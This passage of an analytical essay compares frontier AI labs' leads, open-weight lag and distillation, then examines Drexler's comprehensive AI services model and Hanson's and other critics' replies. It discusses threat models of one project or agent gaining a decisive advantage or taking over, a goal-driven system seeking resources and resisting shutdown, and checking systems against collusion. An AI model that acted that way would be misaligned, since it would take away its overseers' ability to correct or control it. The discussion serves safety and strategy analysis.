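Several companies are close together at the front. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 159.4 on its capabilities index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The margins of error overlap. OpenAI had gained about 8 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so at that pace the four companies were within four or five months of one another. By late November, Parekh rated Anthropic and OpenAI exactly equal on model scores and called the frontier a two-horse race, though that leaves out Google, which was second in the spring.

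Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, show how long an ability takes to become available to everybody. From January to May, the best of them lagged the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. That figure is lenient because it counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled scores. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months.

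Even six months may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests their developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1.

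The lag in hacking ability matters more than most, because a project could use that ability to seize other people's computers. AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2's cyber abilities and judged it still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

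The latest overall figure is shorter. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Some open-weight models are also good enough to compete for customers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

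Released models have leads of a few months. Leads would be this short if innovations were small or if large innovations leaked quickly, and we can't tell which from the size of the lead. At the current pace of economic growth, a lead of a few months is far from a decisive advantage. But if AI progress is accelerating, a three-month lead in December 2026 can contain more progress than a six-month lead did in 2023.

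### What leaks

Rivals have three ways to catch up with a leader that has more computing power: finding better ideas, copying the leader's ideas, and training on the output of the leader's models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much each could help rivals overcome a tenfold gap in computing. Such a gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

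Copying is often quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies followed within months, some using several times less computing power. But even a company that knew exactly what to copy would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving. Leaders also gain ideas and staff from their rivals, because they read their rivals' papers and can pay better salaries. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying closes much of the gap.

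Training on another model's output, called distillation, helps the followers more. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and about 4 billion can be enough to transfer much of a reasoning model's ability to a smaller one. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold, but the evidence is patchy. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in general use.

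Hanson didn't specifically foresee this kind of leakage in his 2008 list. A company that sells access to its model gives up part of its lead, because a follower gets some of the result without learning how the company built the model.

### What stays inside

A company can stop distillation by keeping its best model to itself, at least for a while. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", that was stronger than its top public model, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

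Comparisons of public models therefore understate the two companies' lead over everyone else, and are much less informative about the gap between the two. A decisive advantage requires a lead over the second-best project, which also has hidden models, and no outsider has compared them with the leader's. This is a serious gap in the evidence for Hanson's view, which depends on the best systems being only slightly better than the next best.

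Hidden models can also help to build their successors. In September Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, called the company's Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while outsiders couldn't use it. Sottiaux said it had raised productivity so much that the team would ship some products six months early. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the remark along with OpenAI's figures for its research staff. By mid-August AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day.

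A product team's estimate of its own productivity is weak evidence, and an agent's workday isn't necessarily worth a person's. Still, this is the engine in Kokotajlo's comparison, and it gets stronger each time a company uses a new model before its rivals can. Followers have engines too, but theirs run on older models and far fewer computers.

According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally, mainly because they doubt that the models are safe to release. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe either. Withholding the models would cut off the output that followers train on. The lag of open-weight models could then grow well beyond a few months, even if nobody made another large discovery.

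## How does Drexler's model spread progress across many services?

Companies that use their best models to build the next ones are doing roughly what Drexler described in 2019. Drexler treats AI research as a collection of tasks that AI systems take over one at a time. His basic argument has three steps:

1. As AI advances, it will become able to speed up or take over any task that people do.
2. The parts of AI research that still need people are tasks that people do.
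3. AI will therefore become able to speed up or take over every part of AI research.

The argument's first step is an assumption, and anyone who accepts it will find the conclusion hard to avoid. The argument does not require a machine that rewrites itself.

### How the feedback works

AI research includes inventing training methods, building benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. None of these tasks requires a system that is good at everything. Drexler calls them loosely coupled, meaning people can improve one without redoing the others.

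Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives an early example of automating one such task. Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each of the network's numbers would affect its errors. Researchers used to work out the formulas by hand for each new kind of network, which was slow and error-prone. Software such as Theano automated the mathematics, so many more people could build neural networks.

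By 2017 researchers also had programs that searched for better network designs and learning rules. People still had to decide what the programs should search through, and Drexler expected fundamental ideas to depend on people for some time. He thought even narrow automation could greatly speed up progress, because it shortens the time between having an idea and testing it.

Improvements in one tool help people build better versions of the others. A better search program finds a better network, engineers use that network to build a better coding assistant, and the assistant helps them write the next search program. Each tool can stay fixed while it does its job. Drexler argues that putting this whole process inside one self-improving agent wouldn't simplify it, because the agent would still have to do all the same jobs, and would also have to coordinate them and act on its own.

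Gradual automation can produce rapid acceleration. Suppose a research project consists of ten week-long tasks, done one after another, and AI can cut a task's time to almost nothing. Automating five tasks makes the project twice as fast, and automating nine makes it ten times as fast. In general, automating a fraction f of the work speeds it up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Each automated task saves about a week, but the later ones increase the project's speed much more, and after the last one, human working speed no longer limits the project.

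Even then, experiments would take computing time, which might limit how fast progress could go in calendar time. Drexler measures progress per unit of human effort, which can keep rising without any obvious bound. He makes no assumption about how fast people automate the tasks or in what order, so his model fits an explosion that takes either months or decades.

Drexler's estimate of computing needs suggests that progress could be quick. He compared the share of a machine that a narrow AI task uses with the share of the brain that does something similar. If a task takes up 1 percent of the brain but only 0.1 percent of the machine at the same speed, the machine has about ten times the brain's capacity. From several such comparisons, he concluded that a machine performing 10^15 operations a second probably has at least ten times the capacity of a human brain. The comparisons are rough, since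 nobody knows exactly which brain functions match which programs. But if he is right, hardware was already good enough in 2019, and the remaining obstacles were mostly in software, where automated research could remove them quickly.

One worry is that companies competing on speed would push people out of the research process. Drexler replies that people can participate in the work, which may slow it down, but they can also guide it by setting goals and judging results, or monitor it for danger. They can guide and monitor from outside the research loop, so he thinks a company could automate all the participation without giving up control. He relies on the idea that basic research has no direct effect on the outside world until somebody builds an application from it. That is less reassuring when the systems doing the research can also break into computer networks, as the best models now can.

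### Keeping development apart from use

In Drexler's translation example, one system searches for a good network design, another trains the network on millions of sentence pairs, and users receive the finished translator. The translator doesn't have to learn while it works, and it takes no part in designing its successor. If users find mistakes, the developers can collect them, then train, test and release a new version.

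Drexler thinks people overlook the separation between learning and doing tasks because humans use the same brain for both. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for knowing what to do. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories would still be an expert. In software, the two are routinely separate, and a released model can stay unchanged until its developers replace it.

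The developers also never have to define translation formally. The network learns the task from the examples and the scoring system, and pressure to work efficiently discourages it from doing anything else. Drexler writes that well-optimized parts of a development system "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". He compares this specialization to vehicle design, where a car built for racing can't also carry a busload of passengers.

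Drexler cites research in which Google trained one network to translate between twelve pairs of languages. It used no more parameters than a network for a single pair and performed almost as well. The network represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever language they came from. This fits Drexler's point that a bounded job can draw on broad knowledge, but it also shows that one network can do work that previously took twelve, so separate services don't necessarily require separate systems.

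Separating development from use also favors large developers. Drexler points out that self-driving cars don't have to learn individually. If a company collects data from N cars, it gains experience N times as fast as a single car would, and the training cost per car is 1/N of the total. After one car encounters an unusual problem, the company can correct the software in all the others.

Drexler uses this to argue against picturing AI as an individual that learns from its own experience, but it also affects competition. A company with a million cars learns ten times as fast as a rival with a hundred thousand, which should help it sell more cars and learn faster still. Hanson's 2008 list of things that spread competitors apart includes this cumulative advantage.

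### Why an AGI agent would come late

People often give two reasons for expecting AGI agents. Self-improving AI might become one whether or not anyone wanted it to, or an agent might be so useful that somebody would be sure to build one.

Drexler's argument starts from the order in which abilities would appear. In the usual story of AI takeover, a system becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good enough at everything else to take over the world. Its developers would therefore have an excellent AI research tool before they had a dangerous agent. He expects them to use the tool in their existing research, where they can test its parts separately and see what it produces. They would have little reason to seal it up and let it redesign itself.

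Drexler argues that people value what AI systems do for them, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. No single job needs every possible skill. New jobs will keep requiring new skills, and in Drexler's model, creating those skills is itself a service. This service would discuss a request with the customer, propose designs, build and test a system, and improve it after release. Customers would therefore not need an agent that could do everything.

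Drexler defines "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services to mean the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence. Anything useful that an AGI agent could do therefore counts as a service in his model, including coordinating all the other services behind one smooth interface. This makes it true by definition that an agent can't offer more, so the claim is less conclusive than it looks. An agent could still offer the same things more cheaply or with less delay, which would give people a reason to build one. Later critics of the model have concentrated on this possibility.

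Drexler also doubts that intelligence brings a desire for survival or power. Evolution built self-preservation into every intelligent creature we know because animals that didn't protect themselves left no descendants, whereas developers select models for how well they perform tasks. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from around the start of 2026, he accepts that models can pursue goals and reason about survival, but he sees these as learned abilities that a task may require, not as the whole system's organizing purpose. He also accepts that a system with a persistent, unlimited goal would tend to seek resources and resist being switched off, but he thinks developers can avoid building one.

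Drexler still expects people to build an AGI agent unless somebody actively stops them, partly out of curiosity and partly because it is an old dream. Advanced services would make this easier. He sees no sharp line between a safe set of services and a dangerous agent, and he warns that a group of services might start behaving like an agent without anybody intending it to. People might also deliberately set one up to make as much money as possible.

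Drexler argues that such an agent would arrive in a world that already had very capable services, including ones for defense and strategic advice. This claim is only about the order of events. If progress were fast enough, the agent might follow the services by a few months, which would leave little time to prepare. Drexler usually says that the services "will (or readily could)" come first. The words "readily could" make his claim partly a recommendation, so a company that rushed to build an agent would be ignoring his advice without proving him wrong about what was possible.

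### Decisive advantage and centralization

Drexler explicitly allows that one project could dominate the world, although the main idea of his report might suggest otherwise. He writes that using AI to improve AI could "open a large capability gap" between the leader and the runner-up in a race. If the gap covered important abilities such as hacking, strategic planning or developing technology, it could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

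Drexler does object to one way of reaching that conclusion. Bostrom listed several "superpowers" that a superintelligent system might have. An agent has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so only one agent can have a particular superpower at a time. Drexler distinguishes these from "supercapabilities", which are abilities that would seem enormous by present standards. An ordinary laptop would have given a codebreaker in 1940 an extraordinary advantage, but it gives nobody an advantage today because everyone can buy one. To judge whether an AI system could take over, we therefore need to know everyone else's abilities as well as its own.

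Drexler expects AI capability to be spread widely across the world. He finds it hard to think of a realistic case in which a single AI confined in a box would have more capability than all the AI outside it, though safety researchers have often imagined a powerful AI in a box with only humans outside to control it. Research is spread over many tools and teams, and developers can run any successful design many times, train it on different data and use some copies to check others.

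This is a good argument against one system overpowering everything else, but a weaker one against one owner doing so, because the many copies might all run in the same company's data centers. A project also may not need most of the world's AI capability to be dangerous, as Kokotajlo's 30 percent estimate suggests. The unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are far from most of the world's AI, but nobody outside those companies can use them as a check on the companies.

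Drexler treats the ownership of AI services as a separate question and leaves it open. In 2019 he described AI research as decentralized, with many independent groups in companies and universities, and he thought automated research could continue that way. But he expected automation to increase the advantages of private tools, integrated systems and large corporate resources. If those tools improved quickly, they could create "wide gaps between competing groups" and concentrate the strongest abilities in one leading group.

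A government laboratory could put a thousand separate services under one director, or a thousand companies could each run one, without changing the research tasks. Drexler sees possible uses for both arrangements. Putting the services under one organization would make central control easier, while dividing complementary abilities among several would make the organizations depend on one another and give them reasons to be open. He denies that rapid progress needs a single self-improving agent. He also doubts that any one system will outweigh all the others, but he makes no such claim about companies or countries.

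Drexler also says that the people using AI services may want power. An organization that owns a translation system may gain a great deal from acquiring more money or computers, even though the system itself would not. So services with limited goals could still help a government or company dominate everyone else.

Drexler proposes preparing the world's defenses before a superintelligent agent appears. Advanced AI systems would attack and defend against each other in simulations that favored the attacker. People would then build the defenses that won by a wide margin, watch for physical preparations that might be a threat, and step in when necessary. The defenders could use far more resources than any likely attacker. Drexler adds that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security, which would limit what even a very clever hacker could do.

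Such proofs cover particular pieces of software under stated assumptions, and most of the world's computers have no such protection. The larger difficulty is political, because a defense force strong enough to stop any attacker would itself hold something close to a decisive advantage. Drexler describes this force as impartial but doesn't explain who would make it so, and he says he is setting such questions aside.

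### Small surprises before large ones

Drexler expects that by the time AI produces something enormously surprising, its developers will have seen many smaller surprises and studied what caused them. Low-power nuclear chain reactions came before nuclear explosions, and small aircraft crashed before large ones did. AI programs learned to read handwritten digits before they could recognize objects in photographs, and did both before anybody used them to steer cars.

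It is plausible that developers would see warnings, but other people may not. Fermi's team started its low-power reactor two and a half years before the first nuclear bomb, so the scientists in the secret project had plenty of notice, but the people of Hiroshima had no warning. A series of small surprises inside a laboratory can reach the rest of the world as one large surprise if the laboratory keeps its results secret.

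The conclusion of a July 2025 expert workshop fits this distinction. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes increasingly automated AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though the experts disagreed about how likely that was. Drexler also makes an exception for the case where existing computers are already powerful enough for superhuman AI. He writes that the potential for sudden change would then have no precedent, so experience with earlier technologies may be a poor guide.

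### Agoric computing

Drexler has long worked on getting complex behavior from many limited parts. In 1988, while at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, he wrote several papers with Mark Miller, a computer scientist at the Xerox research center in Palo Alto. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed running large computer systems as markets. They observed that computing had been moving from central to decentralized control, and that prices let people who know only their own situation coordinate with one another. The ULS Workshop Wiki's *AgoricComputation* page quotes their explanation that "agoric" comes from *agora*, the Greek word for a meeting place and market.

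In an agoric system, programs buy and sell access to information, computing power and one another's services. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) describes how this could work for processor time and storage. Programs would bid for processor time in an auction, so an urgent job could go first by paying more. They would negotiate rent for storage space, which also helps with a problem in memory management. If two pieces of data on different owners' machines refer to each other, each machine keeps its piece because the other piece refers to it, even when no program uses either. If storing data requires rent, no program will pay for this pair, and both owners can delete it without having to trust each other.

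The 2019 model has a similar structure. A service can be a customer of narrower services while serving others, and the whole system can do things that no single part can. It is harder to show that the model descends directly from the earlier work than to show the resemblance, though Drexler thanks Miller, among dozens of others, in the acknowledgements. He has also kept the idea that a well-arranged system can produce results its users can trust even if they don't trust every part.

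Prices matter much less in the later model, which affects who holds power. In a real market, many owners make their own decisions, but a single company could divide its computers among thousands of programs by auction every second and still own all of them.

### Drexler's position in 2025 and 2026

Drexler has become more confident that recursive improvement is already happening. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he writes that it is in its early stages, with advances at several levels of AI development at once. He still thinks it requires no breakthrough in self-improvement, and asks in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, "where is the self?" METR's finding that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic fits this description, although a few general models do much of the work there, whereas the 2019 report emphasized many specialized tools.

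Drexler's emphasis has moved from what AI can do to what people should do with it. In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, he argues that AI is making it easier to combine many components into one powerful system. Few research groups used to attempt this because it took so much work. As building things gets easier, choosing what to build first becomes more important. He would like developers to prioritize tools that make the world safer.

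Drexler also describes how people could direct very capable AI systems, based on how institutions carry out large projects such as sending a spacecraft to the Moon. Several systems would propose competing plans, others would criticize them, and people would choose. Specialized systems would then carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets while others watched for problems. Drexler thinks that giving systems opposing jobs would make it hard for them to conspire, and that this arrangement would still work if every part were superintelligent. If he is right, it would also work for a government that wanted to defeat its rivals, because a well-run institution can carry out a harmful plan as effectively as a good one.

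Drexler opposes using AI in that way. In "Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race", a May 2025 essay in his series *AI Prospects*, he argues that nobody can have good reason to be confident of winning such a race. The competitors don't know which algorithms will come next, what their rivals have secretly developed or stolen, how good their own intelligence reports are, or how a conflict between AI systems would go. He expects most of this uncertainty to last until it is too late to change course. The unreleased models of 2026 support his argument about uncertainty.

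He also argues that if AI could multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, the difference between getting half and getting 90 percent should matter less than making sure the growth happens. He assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of resources is worth the same to its owner.

The effect of this assumption depends on what happens to the loser. Suppose two powers each hold half of today's resources and could agree to split all future resources equally. If they race instead, the winner gets 90 percent. The table shows how likely a power must be to win for racing to be a better choice than splitting.

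| Result of losing the race | Resources double | Resources grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| No growth, so the loser keeps what it has now | 54% | 92% |
| The loser gets the remaining 10 percent | 73% | 73% |

Abundance is a strong reason not to race if losing would destroy the growth, for example through a war or a loss of control over AI. If losing only means a smaller share, abundance makes no difference, because under logarithmic utility a given change in share is worth the same whatever the size of the total. In that case, a power that felt 80 percent sure of winning would race. The case against racing would then depend mostly on using Drexler's point about uncertainty to persuade governments that they can't be that sure.

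Drexler knows that abundance alone wouldn't make rivals feel safe, since a rich neighbor can still attack. He therefore wants countries to use AI to build defenses that others can verify are only defensive, and to develop ways to reveal particular facts without giving away all their secrets. He doesn't expect governments to agree to this soon, and thinks official policy may keep favoring competition for some time. He suggests that analysts can meanwhile work out the alternatives in detail, so that a plan is ready if leaders lose faith in winning.

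## How lumpy would AI services be?

Drexler's model needs bounded services to work about as well and as cheaply as one system that does everything. Hanson's own argument was about innovations rather than tasks, but he considered whether services would meet this condition in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, published on 14 February 2019, a month after Drexler's report. He thought economists already knew a good deal about how broad a service would be, because they had spent decades studying firm size.

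### Giant firms and giant AI systems

Marx and Engels expected one monopolist to take over each industry, and the monopolists to merge until a few firms ran everything. Hanson thinks the fear that a few giant AI agents will take over the world is much the same. In both cases, people fear something large that works in private, because they can't tell what it might do. Many of them worry much less about an economy of small firms, where competition limits each firm and outsiders can see more of what goes on.

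According to Hanson, most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. In the comments he explained that he was comparing 1890 with 1960, and he granted that concentration is now modestly higher than in 1960. Those years favor his argument. The United States passed its first federal antitrust law in 1890 and broke up Standard Oil in 1911, so government action may partly explain any change in concentration between 1890 and 1960.

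Hanson acknowledges that firms can become large for reasons other than efficiency. People also fear that firms will grow through market power, collusion and corrupt government. He focuses on efficiency because Drexler's critics did.

### Make or buy

The theory of firm size goes back to the question of why anyone works for a company if markets coordinate people so well. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) mentions weavers in the Lancashire cotton industry who could rent a room and power, and get looms and yarn on credit, so they didn't need an employer. But most workers have an employer, and inside the firm a manager tells them what to do without negotiating a price each time.

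Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree on terms, and check the goods. A firm replaces many such contracts with a single employment contract. But managing people also has a cost, which rises as the firm grows and its managers have more to keep track of. The firm should therefore expand until organizing one more task internally costs as much as buying the same thing from outside. Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) gives the example of an ice cream shop deciding whether to make its own ice cream or buy it from a supplier.

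For a long time economists praised this idea but did little with it. *Coase's theory of the firm* quotes Coase's complaint in 1972 that his paper was "much cited and little used", and suggests that transaction costs explained so much, so easily, that people stopped asking further questions. According to AcaWiki's *The nature of the firm*, Oliver Williamson then made the idea the foundation of a field, transaction cost economics. Williamson asked what makes some contracts harder than others, and his main answer was investments that are worth far more to one customer than to anyone else. Once a supplier has made such an investment, the customer can demand a lower price, because the supplier has nowhere else to sell. A supplier who expects this won't invest, so the customer may have to make the product itself.

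Suppose a company sells software that listens to medical appointments and writes the doctor's notes. It needs speech recognition, which it can buy for $2 million a year, plus $200,000 for contracts and checking. Building its own would cost $1.8 million, plus $1 million to manage the extra team. Buying is cheaper, at $2.2 million against $2.8 million.

Now suppose the notes are much better if the recognizer is trained on recordings from one unusual group of clinics and flags uncertainty between two drug names to the note-writing model. No other customer wants this version, and every update to one part may break the other. If these problems raise the cost of contracts and checking to $1.5 million, buying costs $3.5 million in total, and the company should build instead.

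A company that builds the recognizer itself gets bigger, but the recognizer can remain a separate program with its own tests. So make-or-buy theory is mainly about who owns a component, and Hanson extends it by analogy to how many tasks one system performs. The analogy works well for the reasons to combine things, since tight coordination and interfaces that are hard to specify matter in both cases. It works less well for the limits on combining them, because Coase's firms stop growing when managers can't attend to everything, whereas a neural network that does many tasks is more likely to be limited by the expense of running it on small jobs and the risk that training it for one task will make it worse at another.

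AI could also make firms larger or smaller. Software agents that find suppliers and check their work would make it cheaper to buy from outside, which favors small firms. Agents that manage projects would make it cheaper to do work inside a firm, which favors large ones. We can't tell from the theory which effect will be stronger.

### Hanson's proposals

If large providers of AI services are dangerous, Hanson argues, governments should start by removing the other pressures that make technology firms large. He names four:

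- **Patent pools.** Companies combine their patents and license them together, which can leave a small outsider with little to bargain with.
- **Fixed costs of regulation.** A $5 million compliance bill takes half the revenue of a $10 million firm, but only a twentieth of a percent of the revenue of a $10 billion one.
- **Taxes and rules that apply to trade between firms but not within them.** Eli Dourado's summary of Coase's paper, also called *The Nature of the Firm*, uses the example of furniture. If buying it means paying a tax, a firm has more reason to make its own.
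- **The lack of common carriers in new network industries.** A common carrier, such as a railway, must serve every customer on similar terms.

These are sensible ideas for keeping firms small, but some conflict with other ways of making AI safe. Outside testing of powerful models is a fixed cost, so it burdens small developers most. A common carrier rule might force a company to sell access to a model that it thinks is too dangerous to release. The proposals also omit the cost of training a leading model, which has become the largest fixed cost. That was easier to overlook in early 2019, when training runs were far smaller.

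### Training everything together

Hanson notes that the critics seem to agree with Drexler that the insides of services are harder to see and control than the connections between them. They disagree with him about whether efficiency will produce large "lumps", meaning services that do so many tasks that splitting them up would be very wasteful, and that would be frightening if they had the wrong values.

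Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a widely read summary of Drexler's report, expected such lumps because of end-to-end training, in which one network learns the whole path from input to output and all its parts are trained together. Older speech recognition systems had parts for sounds, words and grammar that engineers built and tuned separately. Shah observed that end-to-end training had beaten such structured systems in computer vision and language, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. He agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured systems need less computing power. But he expected a single system to do better at most tasks once people could build one.

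Two years later he put it more carefully. For any task, the end-to-end system performs better if it has enough data, computing power and model size, at least on the kinds of cases it was trained on. Harder tasks need more of all three. At any given time, then, the hardest tasks that AI can do will need a system with several parts. As computers improve, single networks will take over those tasks, and people will build new multi-part systems for still harder ones.

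Drexler questioned what "end to end" training would mean for a system that drives cars, makes witty conversation and does AI research. These jobs have different inputs and measures of success, so there is no single end to train toward. He also thought narrow training would miss useful knowledge. Children rarely chase balls into the road but often chase them in playgrounds, so a component trained on human behavior in many settings could help a car more than one trained only on traffic. He expected few direct links between skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, and he attributed this to the tasks themselves rather than to the limits of human minds.

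Drexler did allow the parts of a system to be trained together and to exchange signals that no person can read. Shah replied that this loses much of the safety benefit, because the more tightly the parts are joined, the harder it is to tell what information each one has. He conceded that a modular system should handle unfamiliar situations better.

One reader proposed connecting the inner layers of a network that plays the video game Mario to those of a network that translates Greek, then seeing whether training strengthens the connections. Developers of language models have since done something like this on an enormous scale, by training one network on chemistry, astronomy and Greek at the same time. The network learns all three, so the subjects can share a model efficiently, but this doesn't show that knowing Greek helps much with chemistry. Drexler could therefore still be right about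 the tasks.

Another reader pointed out a wide middle ground between a collection of separate tools and a single giant agent. A language service could supply a keyboard corrector, a text classifier and a translator, and each could send its errors back to improve the shared service. This was a better guess about the next few years than either extreme.

Hanson replied that people were reading too much into the latest systems. He agreed that machine learning systems had less visible structure than the software they replaced, but wrote that the best ones still had a lot of structure and that much larger ones would need a lot more. Particular kinds of systems had become more integrated or less integrated many times before, he argued, and we could learn little from those changes about any general trend.

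Drexler's report contains a good example for his view, a mixture-of-experts model that Google researchers built for translation. A managing component chose a few of the model's thousands of small "expert" networks for each fragment of a sentence. The design increased model capacity by up to a thousand times, and many of today's large models use the same idea. The experts specialized during training without anybody assigning them subjects, but they specialized in odd features of grammar and meaning, not in jobs that a customer would recognize. This supports Hanson's claim that big networks have internal structure, but it doesn't give Drexler parts that people can inspect, test and buy separately.

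### Shared skills and a wide coordinator

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe one at a time, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo used the writing of his own essay as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly the whole time he was writing. The impression came from conversations, reading and years of background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide this work between an understanding service and a writing service. He accepted that a mind has parts, but argued that the best parts, and the best signals between them, may make no sense to people, so a developer who insists on parts that people can understand will lose to one who lets training find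 them. He added that if any useful computation counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the human brain, and we learn nothing about a system's safety by calling it a set of services.

Ngo also argued that people use the same mental abilities for almost everything they do. If a thousand services all need to read, remember and reason, it should take less work to build those abilities once. A system that could pick up new tasks as quickly as a person does would also need less retraining, and it would look much more like the general AI that people worry about.

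Drexler answers this question by pointing to the division of labor. A chemical company needs chemists, accountants, engineers and people who deal with customers. They learn their subjects separately and share little of their daily work, and coordinating them requires little of what each of them knows. Putting all this work into one opaque system would reproduce the same divisions where nobody could see them. The argument is good for the work itself but weaker for shared abilities. The chemist and the accountant both spent their childhood learning to read, write and count, and a foundation model is more like that common schooling than like either job.

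Some tasks also have too few past examples for a narrow service to learn from. Scott Alexander's review of the report, *Book Review*, gives the example of planning a defense against nuclear attack, where people rely on common sense gathered from thousands of other subjects. Drexler agrees that such work needs a broad model of the world and the ability to learn on the job, but he would still call it a service. If that is right, a service can be very broad and still have a bounded purpose, so breadth alone is a poor measure of danger.

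Someone or something must also choose the right service for each job. Drexler proposed placing every task and service in a mathematical space, with similar ones close together. A new task would go to the nearest service. If no service was close, the task would go to a slower service that trains new systems. He pointed out that Alibaba already used this kind of search to match shoppers with products at a scale of billions.

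Matching a photograph to an image classifier is fairly easy, but coordinating the services needed to run a company is harder. Ngo thought the coordinator would need broad knowledge and would have to follow plans over long periods, so it might itself become the dangerous general system. He expected Drexler to reply that bounded services could do the coordinating too, which depends on how well that work can be divided. Wei Dai, another critic, asked why somebody in a hurry couldn't connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, give them both internet access, and leave out the human review. Shah thought such a combination would still differ from an agent with one long-term goal, because its aims would depend on what people asked the planner for. But he didn't think Drexler had argued the point strongly enough to convince everyone.

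Hanson thought the critics were ignoring what people already know about software and business. He said they imagined AI as "a glorious new shiny unified thing" with little internal structure. He compared them to beginning programmers, who typically underestimate how hard it is to build a large system without dividing it up.

### Modules in software and in machine learning

Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, was more sympathetic to Drexler. In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), he accepts that modules usually make software easier to develop, but doubts that they matter as much in machine learning, where a new system often relearns what it could have borrowed from another component. But Drexler's report cites Google researchers who found that learned components make up only a small part of most machine learning products. The rest is ordinary software, which people still build in modules.

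McCluskey also worried about delay. Drexler wanted people to break a project like curing cancer into smaller goals and check each one, rather than simply tell an AI system to cure cancer. McCluskey guessed that the checking might delay a cure by hours or by months. Most people would probably accept that for safety, but he found the example close enough to a real temptation to be "unsettling". He also worried that development would go faster if AI systems built the services and people could not easily read the connections between them. He was about 50 percent confident that Drexler's approach and ordinary vigilance would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

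He also wondered whether people underrate decentralized AI the way they once underrated markets. He gave the idea little weight because Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not seem especially prone to that mistake. Hanson found this absurd. If a bias is common, the record of two people is very weak evidence of whether it has distorted a whole debate.

McCluskey proposed a test: a self-driving car should contain more than ten separately trained machine learning modules if Drexler was right about modules, and fewer if he was wrong. The results so far lean against Drexler. Since 2024, Tesla has described its driving software as one network that turns camera images into steering and braking. Waymo also trains much of its system together, but has kept intermediate outputs that engineers can read, such as the positions of nearby objects. Counting modules no longer works very well as a test, because parts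 that are trained together can still do separate jobs.

Hanson's comparison with software was mostly about programs that people write. Programmers divide these programs into parts because nobody can keep a whole program in mind. A training process doesn't have that problem, so the critics had the better argument about the internal structure of models, while Hanson had the better argument about the products that companies build around them.

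### Foundation models

Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who still agreed with much of the report, argued that it had missed the most important development of the years that followed, the foundation model. Developers train one such model at great expense and then adapt it to each job for much less. Many readers of the report had pictured them training a new model from scratch for each job, beginning with the cheapest.

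Barnett illustrated the difference with invented prices. In one world, automating each task costs $1 trillion. In the other, a general model costs $999 billion, and using it to automate each task costs another $1 billion.

| Tasks automated | Separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.01 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
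| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $2 trillion |

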